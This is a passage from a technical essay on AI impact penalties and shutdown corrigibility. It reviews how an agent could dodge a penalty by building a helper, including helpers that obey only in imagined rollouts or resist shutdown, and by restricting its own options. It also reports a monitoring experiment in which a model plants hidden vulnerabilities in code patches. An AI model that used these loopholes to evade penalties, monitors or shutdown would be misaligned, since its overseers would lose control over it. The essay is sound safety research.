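This applies to outcome penalties as well as agent-indexed ones. Suppose the penalty uses a list of facts that includes the air pressure in Dhaka, and the helper starts changing that pressure. If the maker waits this turn, the penalty compares the resulting world with a baseline in which the maker also waits this turn, so both worlds contain the helper and the altered pressure. If the world has some randomness, the two states may differ a little, but the difference then reflects chance as well as anything the agent has done.

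The only remaining constraint on the helper is that its maker must always be able to do nothing. A commenter noted that this assumes the agent gains by building a helper. Armstrong thought it generally would, because designers add the penalty to hinder the agent, and removing that hindrance is usually worth a few turns.

The stakes are easier to see in the corridor with the teleporters than in the two-button world, where getting near the red button doesn't make a robot powerful. In the corridor, a heavily penalised robot can advance only because there is a glowing square every three squares. If the glowing squares were only at the two ends, the robot couldn't move towards the blue button at all.

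A penalty that would immobilise a robot on one map can, on a slightly different map, fail to stop the robot's helper from gaining the power to teleport. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the robot doesn't even have to commit itself to waiting. It can instead assist the helper in dismantling it, since a dismantled robot gains no abilities to penalise.

### Comparing future turns as well

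Inaction rollouts exist to catch delayed effects, and a helper is a delayed effect. Armstrong generalises them by letting the agent follow any fixed policy $\pi_0$ in the projected turns, instead of only doing nothing. Let $s^{(t)}_{t+j}$ be the state that the world would reach $j$ turns after $s_t$ under that policy. The penalty then replaces $V_k$ with a discounted average:

$$\mathrm{RV}_k(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{j}\, V_k\big(s^{(t)}_{t+j}\big).$$

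An average lets a gain on one turn cancel a loss on another. Armstrong also considers a stricter form that applies $f$ to the difference at each turn and then adds the results, so that nothing cancels.

Even the stricter form fails if $\pi_0$ differs from what the maker really does. The maker programs its helper to preserve the maker's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals as long as the maker follows $\pi_0$, and to act without this restriction once the maker departs from it. Every rollout assumes that the maker follows $\pi_0$, so the helper preserves that ability in all of them, and building it incurs no penalty. In reality, the maker stands idle, so it departs from $\pi_0$ on the first turn when $\pi_0$ calls for any other action, and the restriction on the helper ends.

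If $\pi_0$ is to do nothing, this trick fails because the imagined maker and the real one behave identically. Armstrong at first thought the maker could solve this by signaling to the helper that it was not in a rollout, using an action with almost no consequences, such as spinning on the spot. A reader noticed that the signal is itself an action, so the penalty compares a future in which the maker spun and then waited with one in which it only waited. The helper goes all over the place only in the first future, so the maker incurs a penalty for the spin. Armstrong corrected the post and concluded that designers should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts.

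With inaction in both places, the penalty for creating a helper covers everything the helper will go on to do. Suppose the helper ignores orders and will step on the red button ten turns after activation, while the maker waits at its base. After activation, the maker's value for the red-button goal stays at 0.43 for two turns, reaches 0.59 after five and 0.90 after nine, and falls to zero once the button has been used. Without the helper, it would have stayed at 0.43. A penalty on changes in either direction counts all these differences on the turn when the maker activates the helper. If the helper will instead pass right beside the button without stepping on it, the maker's value stays at 0.43 with or without the helper, and the penalty is zero.

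### What Krakovna and Armstrong agreed on

Krakovna had raised rollouts as an objection to the original teleporter example. She argued that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, so its treatment of helpers was not worth discussing. She attributed the agent's escape from the penalty to two features of the example: the auxiliary reward was only for the maker pressing the red button itself, and the helper never went to the button. If the reward had been for anyone pressing the button, and the helper had pressed it, the rollout would have included that event and the agent would have been penalized.

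In general, she concluded, an agent can build a helper without raising the penalty only if the helper achieves none of the auxiliary rewards, and designers can choose rewards that make such helpers rare. Her example was a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the helper's creation. In a static world, an agent that builds nothing and waits stays in that state for ever, but if it builds a helper and waits, the state changes at least once.

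Armstrong gave two answers in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. First, he thought her reward required a general way of identifying helpers, a problem he suspected was unsolvable. Second, creating a helper has to incur a larger penalty than doing the task another way, not just some penalty. Doing nothing for ever will always incur a smaller penalty, but designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the weights to allow that. A helper can control the auxiliary rewards far more finely than most actions can, and building one may be the useful action with the smallest penalty.

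Krakovna seems right on the first point. As she replied, the designer needs to recognise only the starting state, not tell the others apart. She accepted that the second comparison mattered, and her own example shows the difficulty. An agent that walks to the blue button also leaves the starting state, so a reward for leaving it counts against ordinary work as much as against building a helper.

Krakovna also pointed out why an agent might prefer to delegate under this baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at a bend means driving off the road. A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts therefore compares every turn of the wheel with a crash, and penalises the agent at each bend for making a difference. The inaction baseline compares the journey with a world in which the agent never acted, so it doesn't repeatedly penalise the agent for staying on the road.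 By building a helper to drive and then waiting, the agent swaps the harsher comparison for the milder one. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault in inaction rollouts that needed fixing, whether or not helpers are involved.

On the main question, Armstrong and Krakovna ended up agreeing that the stepwise baseline in effect becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the helper. After that, the agent waits for the rest of the episode, so its real future coincides with the inaction rollout. One commenter objected that the stepwise baseline normally moves forward every turn. Their point still holds for this agent because it stays idle. The baseline moves forward, but every later comparison gives zero, which leaves only the one made at creation. The same commenter asked why the baseline shouldn't just be the previous state. Armstrong replied that this would go wrong for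 rewards that vary with time, and wouldn't prevent the agent from creating helpers either.

Rollouts therefore restore the three-case result, including its weakness on gains. In the teleporter corridor, the helper may no longer press the red button, but it may still gain the ability to teleport. The agent also has slightly more freedom than under a true inaction baseline, because it can choose when the comparison starts.

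### How much command the maker should keep

Under the inaction baseline, the maker can't make the penalty vanish just by waiting, and has to decide how far the helper will obey it. In the two-button world, the baseline value stays at $\gamma^8$. A penalty on gains costs a lone robot

$$D = \max\big(0,\ \gamma^{d} - \gamma^{8}\big)$$

on each turn that it spends at distance $d$ from the red button. This is 0.16 at five moves and 0.47 at one.

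Suppose the robot is back at its base and sends an obedient helper down the short corridor. When the helper is directly above the red button, its maker could shout "go south", and the button would go down one turn later. The maker's value is therefore $\gamma$, and it incurs the full 0.47 penalty even though it is eight moves away and does not intend to shout. To avoid this, an obedient helper would have to take the winding corridor like its maker, so building it would waste time. The maker can use a helper in the short corridor without the penalty only if it gives up command of that helper.

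The helper's program in this case differs in its second half from the one under the stepwise baseline. The helper does nothing until it sees that the maker is not pursuing the red-button goal, and then acts freely *within certain restrictions*, such as never stepping on the red button. The initial inaction keeps the maker's measured ability at its old level, and the restrictions keep it there afterward. Outside a toy world, it may also have to compensate the maker for the resources used to build the helper.

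The advice reverses when the maker must keep an ability, as when maker and helper have only one pair of legs between them. In that example, the maker starts 15 moves from the red button, so the baseline value is $\gamma^{15}$, or 0.206. If it gives its legs to an independent helper, it incurs a penalty of 0.206 each turn, starting immediately if the helper never presses the button, or after the press if it does.

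With an obedient helper, the maker's value is $\gamma^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of turns between the order and the button press. The penalty is zero as long as $m$ is at most 15, so the helper can go anywhere, including to the blue button, provided it could get back and press the red one within 15 turns of the order. If the penalty covers changes in both directions, $m$ has to equal the baseline distance exactly, so a helper that is closer than that has to delay pressing the button.

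The same idea extends to any number of goals. Suppose the helper has disabled its maker, with the maker's cooperation, so that all the maker can do is stay silent or make a request $a_k$, meaning "please increase goal $k$". For each goal the helper needs two responses:

$$v_k\big(s,[\varnothing,\rho_0]\big) \le V_k(s') \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_k\big(s,[a_k,\rho_k]\big) = V_k(s').$$

Here $\rho_0$ is what the helper does if the maker stays silent, and it must not push goal $k$ above the baseline value. The policy $\rho_k$ is the helper's response to a request for goal $k$, and it must bring the goal to exactly the baseline. The helper needs only enough power to reach the baseline on every goal, since a helper that could overshoot can always do less. The maker's best policy for goal $k$ is then to ask. Its ability therefore equals the baseline on every goal, and the penalty is zero, even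 though the maker never actually asks.

Armstrong's post ends with the extreme case, in which the maker is boxed up inside its own helper. The helper would obey orders in circumstances that will never arise. Its only real limit is the weaker penalty on what the two agents actually do, and that penalty doesn't prevent it from amassing power. In effect, the helper is the original agent with fewer restrictions. A designer who checked only for obedience would conclude that the helper was obedient, based on requests that the maker never makes.

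### Escaping the penalty without a helper

A lone agent can also lower its penalty by giving up options, like the robot that made itself unable to turn. Armstrong gave a numerical example in another gridworld, where the robot starts 7 moves from the red button. One route to the blue button takes 8 turns and passes within 3 moves of the red button. The other takes 46 turns and goes as far as 30 moves from the red button. Pressing the blue button is worth $r$, and the red-button goal is worth $p$.

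Under the stepwise baseline, a move from distance $n$ to distance $m$ incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. Most of these terms cancel along a route. The short route takes the robot from 7 moves away to 3 and back to 7, for a total penalty of $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. The total penalty for the long route is $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$.

Suppose the robot can also block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, with $n$ above 30. The quickest way to the red button is then to wait until the block ends and take three steps south. The robot's value for that goal drops at once from $p\gamma^7$ to $p\gamma^{n+3}$, and the robot incurs one penalty. It can then take the short route without further penalty, because nothing it does on the way changes how soon it could press the red button. The table uses $r = 2$, $p = 1$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and a block of 40 turns.

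| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.336 | 0.605 | −0.269 |
| Long route | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Block south, then short route | 0.336 | 0.210 | 0.126 |

Without the block, the penalty is large enough to keep the robot at home. With the block, the robot takes the route that the designers meant to discourage. It gives up nothing it intended to use, because it was never going to turn south. The same loophole exists under the inaction baseline, where the robot would arrange to be unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven turns, however close its route runs to the button.

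An agent that gains by restricting its own later actions in this way is time-inconsistent: its preferences now differ from those it will have later. It can be exploited, since it will pay to prevent choices that its later self would pay to get back. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) considered whether the inconsistency comes from a baseline that resets every turn or from the maximum over the agent's own policies inside $V_k$, and concluded that it comes from the maximum. A penalty of this kind depends on the environment, the actual state, the baseline state and the set of actions available to the agent. Without the dependence on the set of actions, it would be an ordinary reward function of the present state and perhaps the previous one, and an agent maximising such a reward has no reason to shrink its own set of actions.

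The helper examples tend to mix two separate faults. The first is that, with a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, an agent can defeat the penalty by building a helper and then waiting. This happens even with an outcome penalty, which gives a lone agent no motive to restrict itself because it includes no maximum over the agent's policies. The second is that an agent-indexed penalty rewards the agent for giving up options. Switching to an inaction baseline keeps the penalty from collapsing when the agent waits, but it doesn't remove this reward.

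Armstrong qualified his own diagnosis. Instead of removing "go south" from the robot's actions, one can describe the robot as having entered a new state in which going south has the same effect as standing still. The set of actions is then unchanged and the agent is formally time-consistent, but it prefers to enter states where some actions do nothing. The robot behaves almost identically under either description, so a proof that an agent is time-consistent offers little reassurance here.

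A commenter under the post asked who computes the penalty. If it is computed outside the agent, the calculation could still assume the agent has all its original options. The agent would then gain nothing by restricting itself unless it convinced whoever computes the penalty that its options had really shrunk. In the extreme case, the agent could announce that it will always follow the lowest-penalty policy that still achieves its goals. If whoever computes the penalty believed this, they would stop counting the dangerous options.

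Ignoring such announcements would deal with mere promises, but it works less well for physical changes. A calculator that still counted legs a robot had given away would miss a real loss of ability, which a duty to keep that ability is supposed to register. Ignoring announcements also does little about helpers. A maker can send out a robot that does not obey orders without changing the maker's own options, because the maker never had the option of commanding that robot. To add this option, the calculator would have to evaluate the helper's possible policies, which requires identifying the helper first.

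Another reader thought that self-restriction might sometimes be welcome. An agent that makes progress on its task by becoming more powerful only in one narrow, specialised way is doing roughly what designers of low-impact agents hope for. A robot that truly can't turn south won't press the red button even if its goals change halfway down the corridor. That safety lasts only as long as the restriction, which in the example expires after 40 turns. A helper gives the maker the same reduction in penalty without even this temporary safety, because the ability to press the button still exists in a machine that the penalty doesn't measure.

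## Limits on outcomes, and attempts to repair limits on power

An outcome penalty can restrain a helper because it does not refer to any particular machine's abilities. In the twenty billion questions proposal, a signal along a wire switches the AI on. Part of the wire runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through, and let $V_w$ be the values that the listed facts take in world $w$. In symbols, the penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed is

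$$D = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The probability given $\neg X$ is calculated for a world in which the AI never started, so nothing the AI does can change it. The probability given $X$ covers everything that follows from switching the AI on, including whatever its helpers do. One of the suggested facts is the average night-time brightness at the South Pole. If a helper builds a floodlit factory there, a combination of values that was almost impossible without the AI might become 90% likely, and the penalty would be about 0.9. The penalty would be the same if the AI built the factory itself.

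In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that under the inaction baseline, a helper doesn't get around this kind of penalty, whether the helper is independent or an extension of its maker. Designers also don't have to define "helper". The conclusion doesn't hold for the stepwise baseline, where the maker can still bring the penalty to zero by waiting.

### What an outcome penalty misses

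The penalty responds only to changes in the listed facts. A helper that collects passwords without using them changes almost nothing on the list, however powerful it becomes. Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the facts to any values it wanted, so the penalty has to stop it before it gets that far. They expected a long and varied list to do this, because each added fact is another constraint that the AI has to satisfy along with the rest. But this works only if gaining power changes something on the list, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

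Designers also have to leave out facts tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. They could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation. The list therefore covers the AI's immediate surroundings poorly, and the AI would probably assemble its first helper there. Armstrong noted that an AI might also want to build a helper far away, outside the area the listed facts cover. He didn't consider this problem specific to helpers, since the AI would have the same reason to go there itself.

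Useful work changes the world too. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that even the news that an AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI, so that every action had a large impact. One of their remedies is to exempt the AI's message, $O$, by comparing worlds that contain the same message:

$$D_O = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\big|.$$

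In the world without the AI, a random process happens to produce the message $O$. Anything people do because of the message happens in both worlds, so it cancels out. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous. If it contained a program for a helper and somebody ran the program, the helper's effects would cancel out too.

Another remedy has AIs create helpers. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Alice has to keep her impact low only in worlds where Bob is off, and Bob only in worlds where Alice is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so neither is penalized for the hit. This fails if they are robots that can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore considered having each AI write a program for a helper, based on general concepts of low impact that the AI had learned from the case where the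 other is off. The helper would then aim the laser. But a concept such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits that case perfectly, and Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

### Turner's repair of attainable utility

In 2020 Alex Turner, one of the researchers who had proposed attainable utility, tried to repair the limit on power instead. He started from the conjecture that goals that conflict with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, designers could prevent catastrophes by removing the agent's incentive to gain power, without listing the outcomes they care about.

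Turner first considered a single auxiliary reward for survival, worth 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Gathering resources, avoiding deactivation and taking over the world would all increase the agent's ability to earn this reward. But a clever agent could build a version of Armstrong's conditional helper, which would hold the agent to its original chance of surviving whenever it tried to maximise survival. The agent could then gain power without increasing its measured ability to earn the reward.

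The trick depends on a difference between the goal the agent pursues and the goal in the penalty. Turner removed the difference by making the agent's own task reward, $R$, the auxiliary goal. A machine that kept the agent from becoming better at earning $R$ would also keep it from earning more $R$, so the agent would have little reason to build one. The agent's full objective is still $R$ minus a penalty, but the penalty can't raise the total, so the agent's ability to achieve the full objective can't exceed its ability to achieve $R$.

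This change penalised the agent for all the extra reward it earned, so Turner ignored the immediate reward from an action and compared only the values of the states that follow. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if an agent that maximises immediate reward is safe.

Turner then changed the scale. The earlier formula divided the penalty by the value of doing nothing, so the penalty shrank as the agent grew more powerful. A one-turn comparison also gave almost no penalty to an agent that prevented a shutdown due in five minutes. He divided instead by what the agent loses if it waits for one turn. If it loses nothing, waiting is already optimal, and the agent should wait. Finally, he penalised only increases in ability, because a cautious agent often has to pass up chances to earn $R$. The result, which Turner numbered equation 5, is

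$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\; 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s'$ is the state after action $a$ and $s''$ is the state after doing nothing.

If a robot is three moves from a button worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is 0.729. A step forward raises this to 0.81, which is 0.081 more than if it had waited. Waiting a turn would reduce its value by $0.729 - 0.656 = 0.073$. The penalty for the step is $\lambda$ times the ratio of these two differences, or about $1.11\lambda$. The penalty would be the same thirty moves away, because both differences shrink by the same factor. Every step along the best route therefore incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$ until the reward arrives.

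Turner tested the formula in a gridworld where the agent can disable its off switch and then finish the level for a reward of 1. The agent disabled the switch whenever $\lambda$ was at most 1 with the earlier version, but only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125 with equation 5. The penalty came from following the best route before the goal, not from reaching it, so deterring an agent with a shorter route should require a larger $\lambda$. Turner left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments.

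### The loophole that remains

Equation 5 still compares each action with one turn of doing nothing. Once a helper exists, its maker can do nothing on every turn and incur no further penalty. The formula could prevent this only by placing a large penalty on building the helper, and Armstrong described a way to avoid that penalty too, based on a problem that a reader named Ofer pointed out.

Suppose the helper takes $N$ turns to build. Its maker programs it to restrain the maker for one turn and then maximise $R$ if it is ready after $N$ turns. If it is ready after $N+1$ turns, it starts maximising $R$ at once. On any turn during construction, the maker can continue or pause. Either way, the helper starts maximising $R$ at the same time, so the expected value of $R$ is the same. The numerator of the fraction is therefore zero, and so is the penalty.

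Armstrong assumed only that building the helper was close to optimal. If it were exactly optimal, pausing would be too, and the denominator would also be zero. Turner's rule for that case would make the agent wait, at least for that turn. The rule blocks one version of the plan but doesn't help once the helper is running.

Turner accepted the problem but didn't think it was fatal. He wrote that critics had repeatedly claimed some flaw doomed attainable utility, and that the flaw had usually turned out to be a design choice he could change. This problem had survived all his other improvements, which he took as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix. Armstrong thought the underlying fault was that an agent can change what $V_R$ measures by restricting its own future actions. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to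 do this. His record of fixing other flaws is weak grounds for optimism here, because none of those fixes changed the comparison with inaction that makes this loophole possible.

### What the repair gives up

Krakovna objected to using the agent's own reward in the penalty at all. She argued that random auxiliary rewards cover the outcomes that matter to people fairly well. The agent's reward usually doesn't, and if it did, designers wouldn't need an impact penalty. She imagined an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. The repaired penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, which make it better at the task, but not from accidentally releasing a virus, as long as the resulting pandemic didn't help it design more.

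The repair might lose benefits that the earlier version showed in experiments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested that version in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent can disturb patterns of green cells that its task reward ignores. They penalised changes in the agent's ability to earn a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network had learned without any information about the task. In levels where new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 11% more reward than one trained without the penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. In another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

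Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying patterns makes an agent less able to achieve many different goals at once. If so, the benefit comes from penalising losses in ability. Under the inaction baseline, a helper can't undermine that part of the penalty, but Equation 5 drops it and penalises only gains.

Krakovna also expected the repaired agent either to do nothing or to maximise its reward, depending on $\lambda$. For example, each step costs the same amount for the robot three moves from its button, so it goes all the way if the reward is large enough and otherwise stays where it is. Krakovna wanted a test with no helpers, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers would have to show that the agent chose the first option, and didn't only switch between the other two as they changed $\lambda$.

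Turner agreed that equation 5 would do badly in SafeLife, but said his conjecture concerned agents that can gain power over others, and SafeLife contains nobody to gain power over. He was more worried about superintelligent systems, which might avoid breaking vases as long as people could punish them for it. He thought random auxiliary rewards were inadequate for such systems, because the agent could build something that held the rewards' values constant. He also accepted that his preliminary equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. Krakovna remained unconvinced by the conjecture, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone seeking power.

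Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether an agent could optimise for a goal without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah answered that the order makes sense only because it names the forbidden changes. Even then, he didn't know whether it would forbid repairing a machine, making people work longer hours or finding better steel. Defining "helper" raises a similar problem, because in both cases the designer has to draw a boundary that an agent has reasons to test.

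### Measuring people's abilities instead

Shah also set out the assumption behind Krakovna's objection. People need to remain able to pursue their own goals, but the penalty measures how well the AI can pursue its goal. Limiting the AI's ability therefore protects people only if an AI with little power reliably leaves them able to get what they want. Shah doubted that it would, unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing. An alternative is to measure people's abilities directly.

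Heitzig and Potham do this with a person's chances of reaching various goals. In the two-room example, a helper that takes the key lowers those chances as much as the robot would have, even if the robot doesn't classify the helper as an agent. The calculation also uses the robot's actual policy, not the best policy for some other goal. A helper therefore can't lower the robot's measured impact by promising to behave differently if the robot changes its goal.

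The robot's objective combines these chances across goals, people and time, with extra weight on people who have little power. Heitzig and Potham mainly study a robot that tries to increase the total, but they also mention using it as a constraint, for example by requiring that the total never fall below its starting value. The robot would then have a duty to preserve an ability that belongs to people. Heitzig and Potham caution that such a requirement might be impossible to satisfy.

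This approach doesn't restore the limit on the AI's own power. A robot that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power seeking and say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people also gain power. A helper could become very powerful in the same way, as long as the robot's model predicts no loss of human options. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. A model that left out the helper also wouldn't include the helper's effects on people's options.

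*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version in a gridworld with one robot and one person. A locked door stood between the person and a goal the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. That version also encourages the robot to make commitments, by assuming that people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. These commitments restrict only the robot's own actions. A robot that had promised not to lock a door could keep its promise and still have a helper lock it, although this would reduce the person's measured power.

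Designers also have to decide whose abilities to include. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one user's influence over the future in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. The assistants' objective included only the user, so it didn't penalize this loss. The study measured influence by how much a person's actions reveal about the state several turns later. This measure falls when the bystander's choices no longer affect which outcome occurs, even if every outcome remains possible, whereas a reachability measure might not change. It would also fall if a helper caused the loss.

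*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models by using human empowerment as a training signal for an assistant. A helper's effects can influence what the assistant learns from such a signal only if the helper acts during training.

A narrower approach protects people's ability to switch the agent off. Nayebi penalises any change in the expected chance that they can do so. The penalty is the same whether the agent or a helper cuts the switch's wire, because either act changes whether the switch works. Nayebi's one-round version of attainable utility likewise compares expected features of the world before and after an action, without a maximum over the agent's policies, so it behaves more like an outcome penalty despite its name. A comparison over one round would still miss a helper that cut the wire later.

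### Calibrated penalties on current models

Most of these proposals have had tests only in small artificial worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, adapts attainable utility to language-model agents. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score $U(s,a)$. One of them is a cautious baseline action, $a_0$, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Weaker models or other overseers then score every action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for the baseline:

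$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The system chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the result was, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after harmful actions and gradually less cautious after harmless ones. This addresses Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about finding the right weight by trial and error, though the system may have to cause some harm before it becomes cautious enough.

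Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to turn $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The second term shrinks towards zero over time. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. Because the guarantee concerns an average, Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

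The experimenters tested the method on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it was told to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch never contained a planted vulnerability and served as the baseline. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch ten times. Each time, the model was shown only the patch and four random files from the project.

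| Setting | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of planted vulnerabilities close to the target but considerably reduced usefulness. With a 5% target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the baseline. The trade-off was better in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records ethical violations. A 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing reward.

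The formal model has only one acting agent, and its overseers only score actions. If launching a helper were one of the proposed actions, the overseers could consider what the helper might do, which a penalty on the agent's own abilities can't account for. But they would have to recognise the danger before the launch. In the software tests, they looked for flaws in a finished patch, which is easier than predicting what a new agent will do over many turns.

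If the agent launches a harmful helper, the guarantee no longer applies. The penalty for the baseline action, doing nothing, is always zero because the formula compares that action with itself. The proof also requires the baseline to be harmless, but doing nothing while the helper works may allow more harm on every turn. If the system counts that harm as a loss, it raises the penalty weight $\lambda$, which makes the agent more likely to do nothing. A higher weight could stop the agent from launching another helper, but the first would keep running.

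## Shutdown and correction duties in the agents an agent creates

Designers may also require an agent to let people stop or correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators intervene to correct it. An agent with almost any goal has reasons not to cooperate. For example, a robot that has to deliver a parcel will fail if somebody switches it off on the way.

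Soares and colleagues wanted an agent's duty to shut down on command to extend to any agents it creates. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) restates their five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not prevent the press, and should not cause it. It should build helpers and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues examined several ways of writing a goal that would produce this behavior, found none that met all five requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

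New agents must preserve people's ability to stop the whole system as it grows. Armstrong's theorem doesn't cover this requirement because it concerns what the maker can achieve, and a maker that anyone can switch off could still build a helper that nobody can switch off.

### Why indifference to shutdown is not enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model shutdown in two stages. The AI makes a first decision, a person then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI makes a second decision. Utility indifference, one of the proposals that Soares and colleagues analysed, gives the agent a compensating reward if the request arrives. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the normal task and $R^S$ the reward for shutting down properly. For a first-stage plan $\pi_1$, the compensation is

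$$f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \text{continue}] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \text{shut down}].$$

Adding this to the shutdown reward gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected without the interruption, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke the request.

But the compensation also covers any damage a helper does after the shutdown request. In this invented example, an agent can build either a helper that people can stop or a slightly more productive one that they can't. A helper that keeps running after the request causes a loss of 100.

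| Helper | Reward if the agent continues | Shutdown reward | Compensation | Total if shut down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stoppable | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Unstoppable | 14 | −100 | 114 | 14 |

The agent builds the unstoppable helper because the compensation grows by exactly as much as the penalty. It makes its first decision as though the request will never come, so it doesn't prepare for it.

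Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, removes the compensation and adds up the results of two imagined cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{continue})] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{shut down})].$$

The "do" means the calculation sets the person's request directly, so the agent can't raise its score by influencing which request arrives. The stoppable helper now scores 13 and the unstoppable one $14 - 100 = -86$, so the agent prepares for both requests and builds the helper that people can stop.

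Carey and Everitt's proofs reflect this difference. For causal indifference, they assume that at least one policy obeys the request. For utility indifference, they must assume that every first-stage plan the agent might choose leaves complete shutdown possible, which rules out the unstoppable helper in advance. Both proofs also assume that people will ask for shutdown when they need it, which neither method ensures. Helpers that would obey a request therefore offer little protection if their maker has influenced people not to make one. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, both kinds of agent manipulate the person, who then sometimes fails to ask. The person's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

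### Counting shutdown for the whole group

The figure of −100 assumes that the shutdown reward takes the running helper into account. Carey and Everitt build this into their definition of shutdown. Their variable $S$ equals 0 only when the AI system and any helpers have shut down. It is separate from the AI's second decision, so the AI can decide to obey and still fail because of something it built earlier. With $H = 0$ for a shutdown request, their condition for obedience is

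$$P\big(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)\big) = 1.$$

An agent that promptly shuts itself down but leaves its helper running does not meet this condition. Like an outcome penalty, the condition applies no matter which machine is still running.

Carey and Everitt add two more conditions. The agent must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting everything down would not leave the person with negative expected utility. Caution matters especially when an agent delegates, because people may be unwilling to stop a helper that runs an electricity network, for example, even though it would obey. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the person non-negative expected utility.

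Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to these conditions. Designers would have difficulty using it directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could give it to the agent as its goal and would have much less need for shutdown requests. Obedience doesn't require the function, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that switching a system off may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent should cease its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

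People therefore face the difficulty of defining "helper" again when they have to decide whether everything has stopped. It may be easier to handle then, because they can look for continuing activity even if nobody classified every machine and program when the agent made it. That check would still miss a dormant helper.

### Holtman's split between helpers and successors

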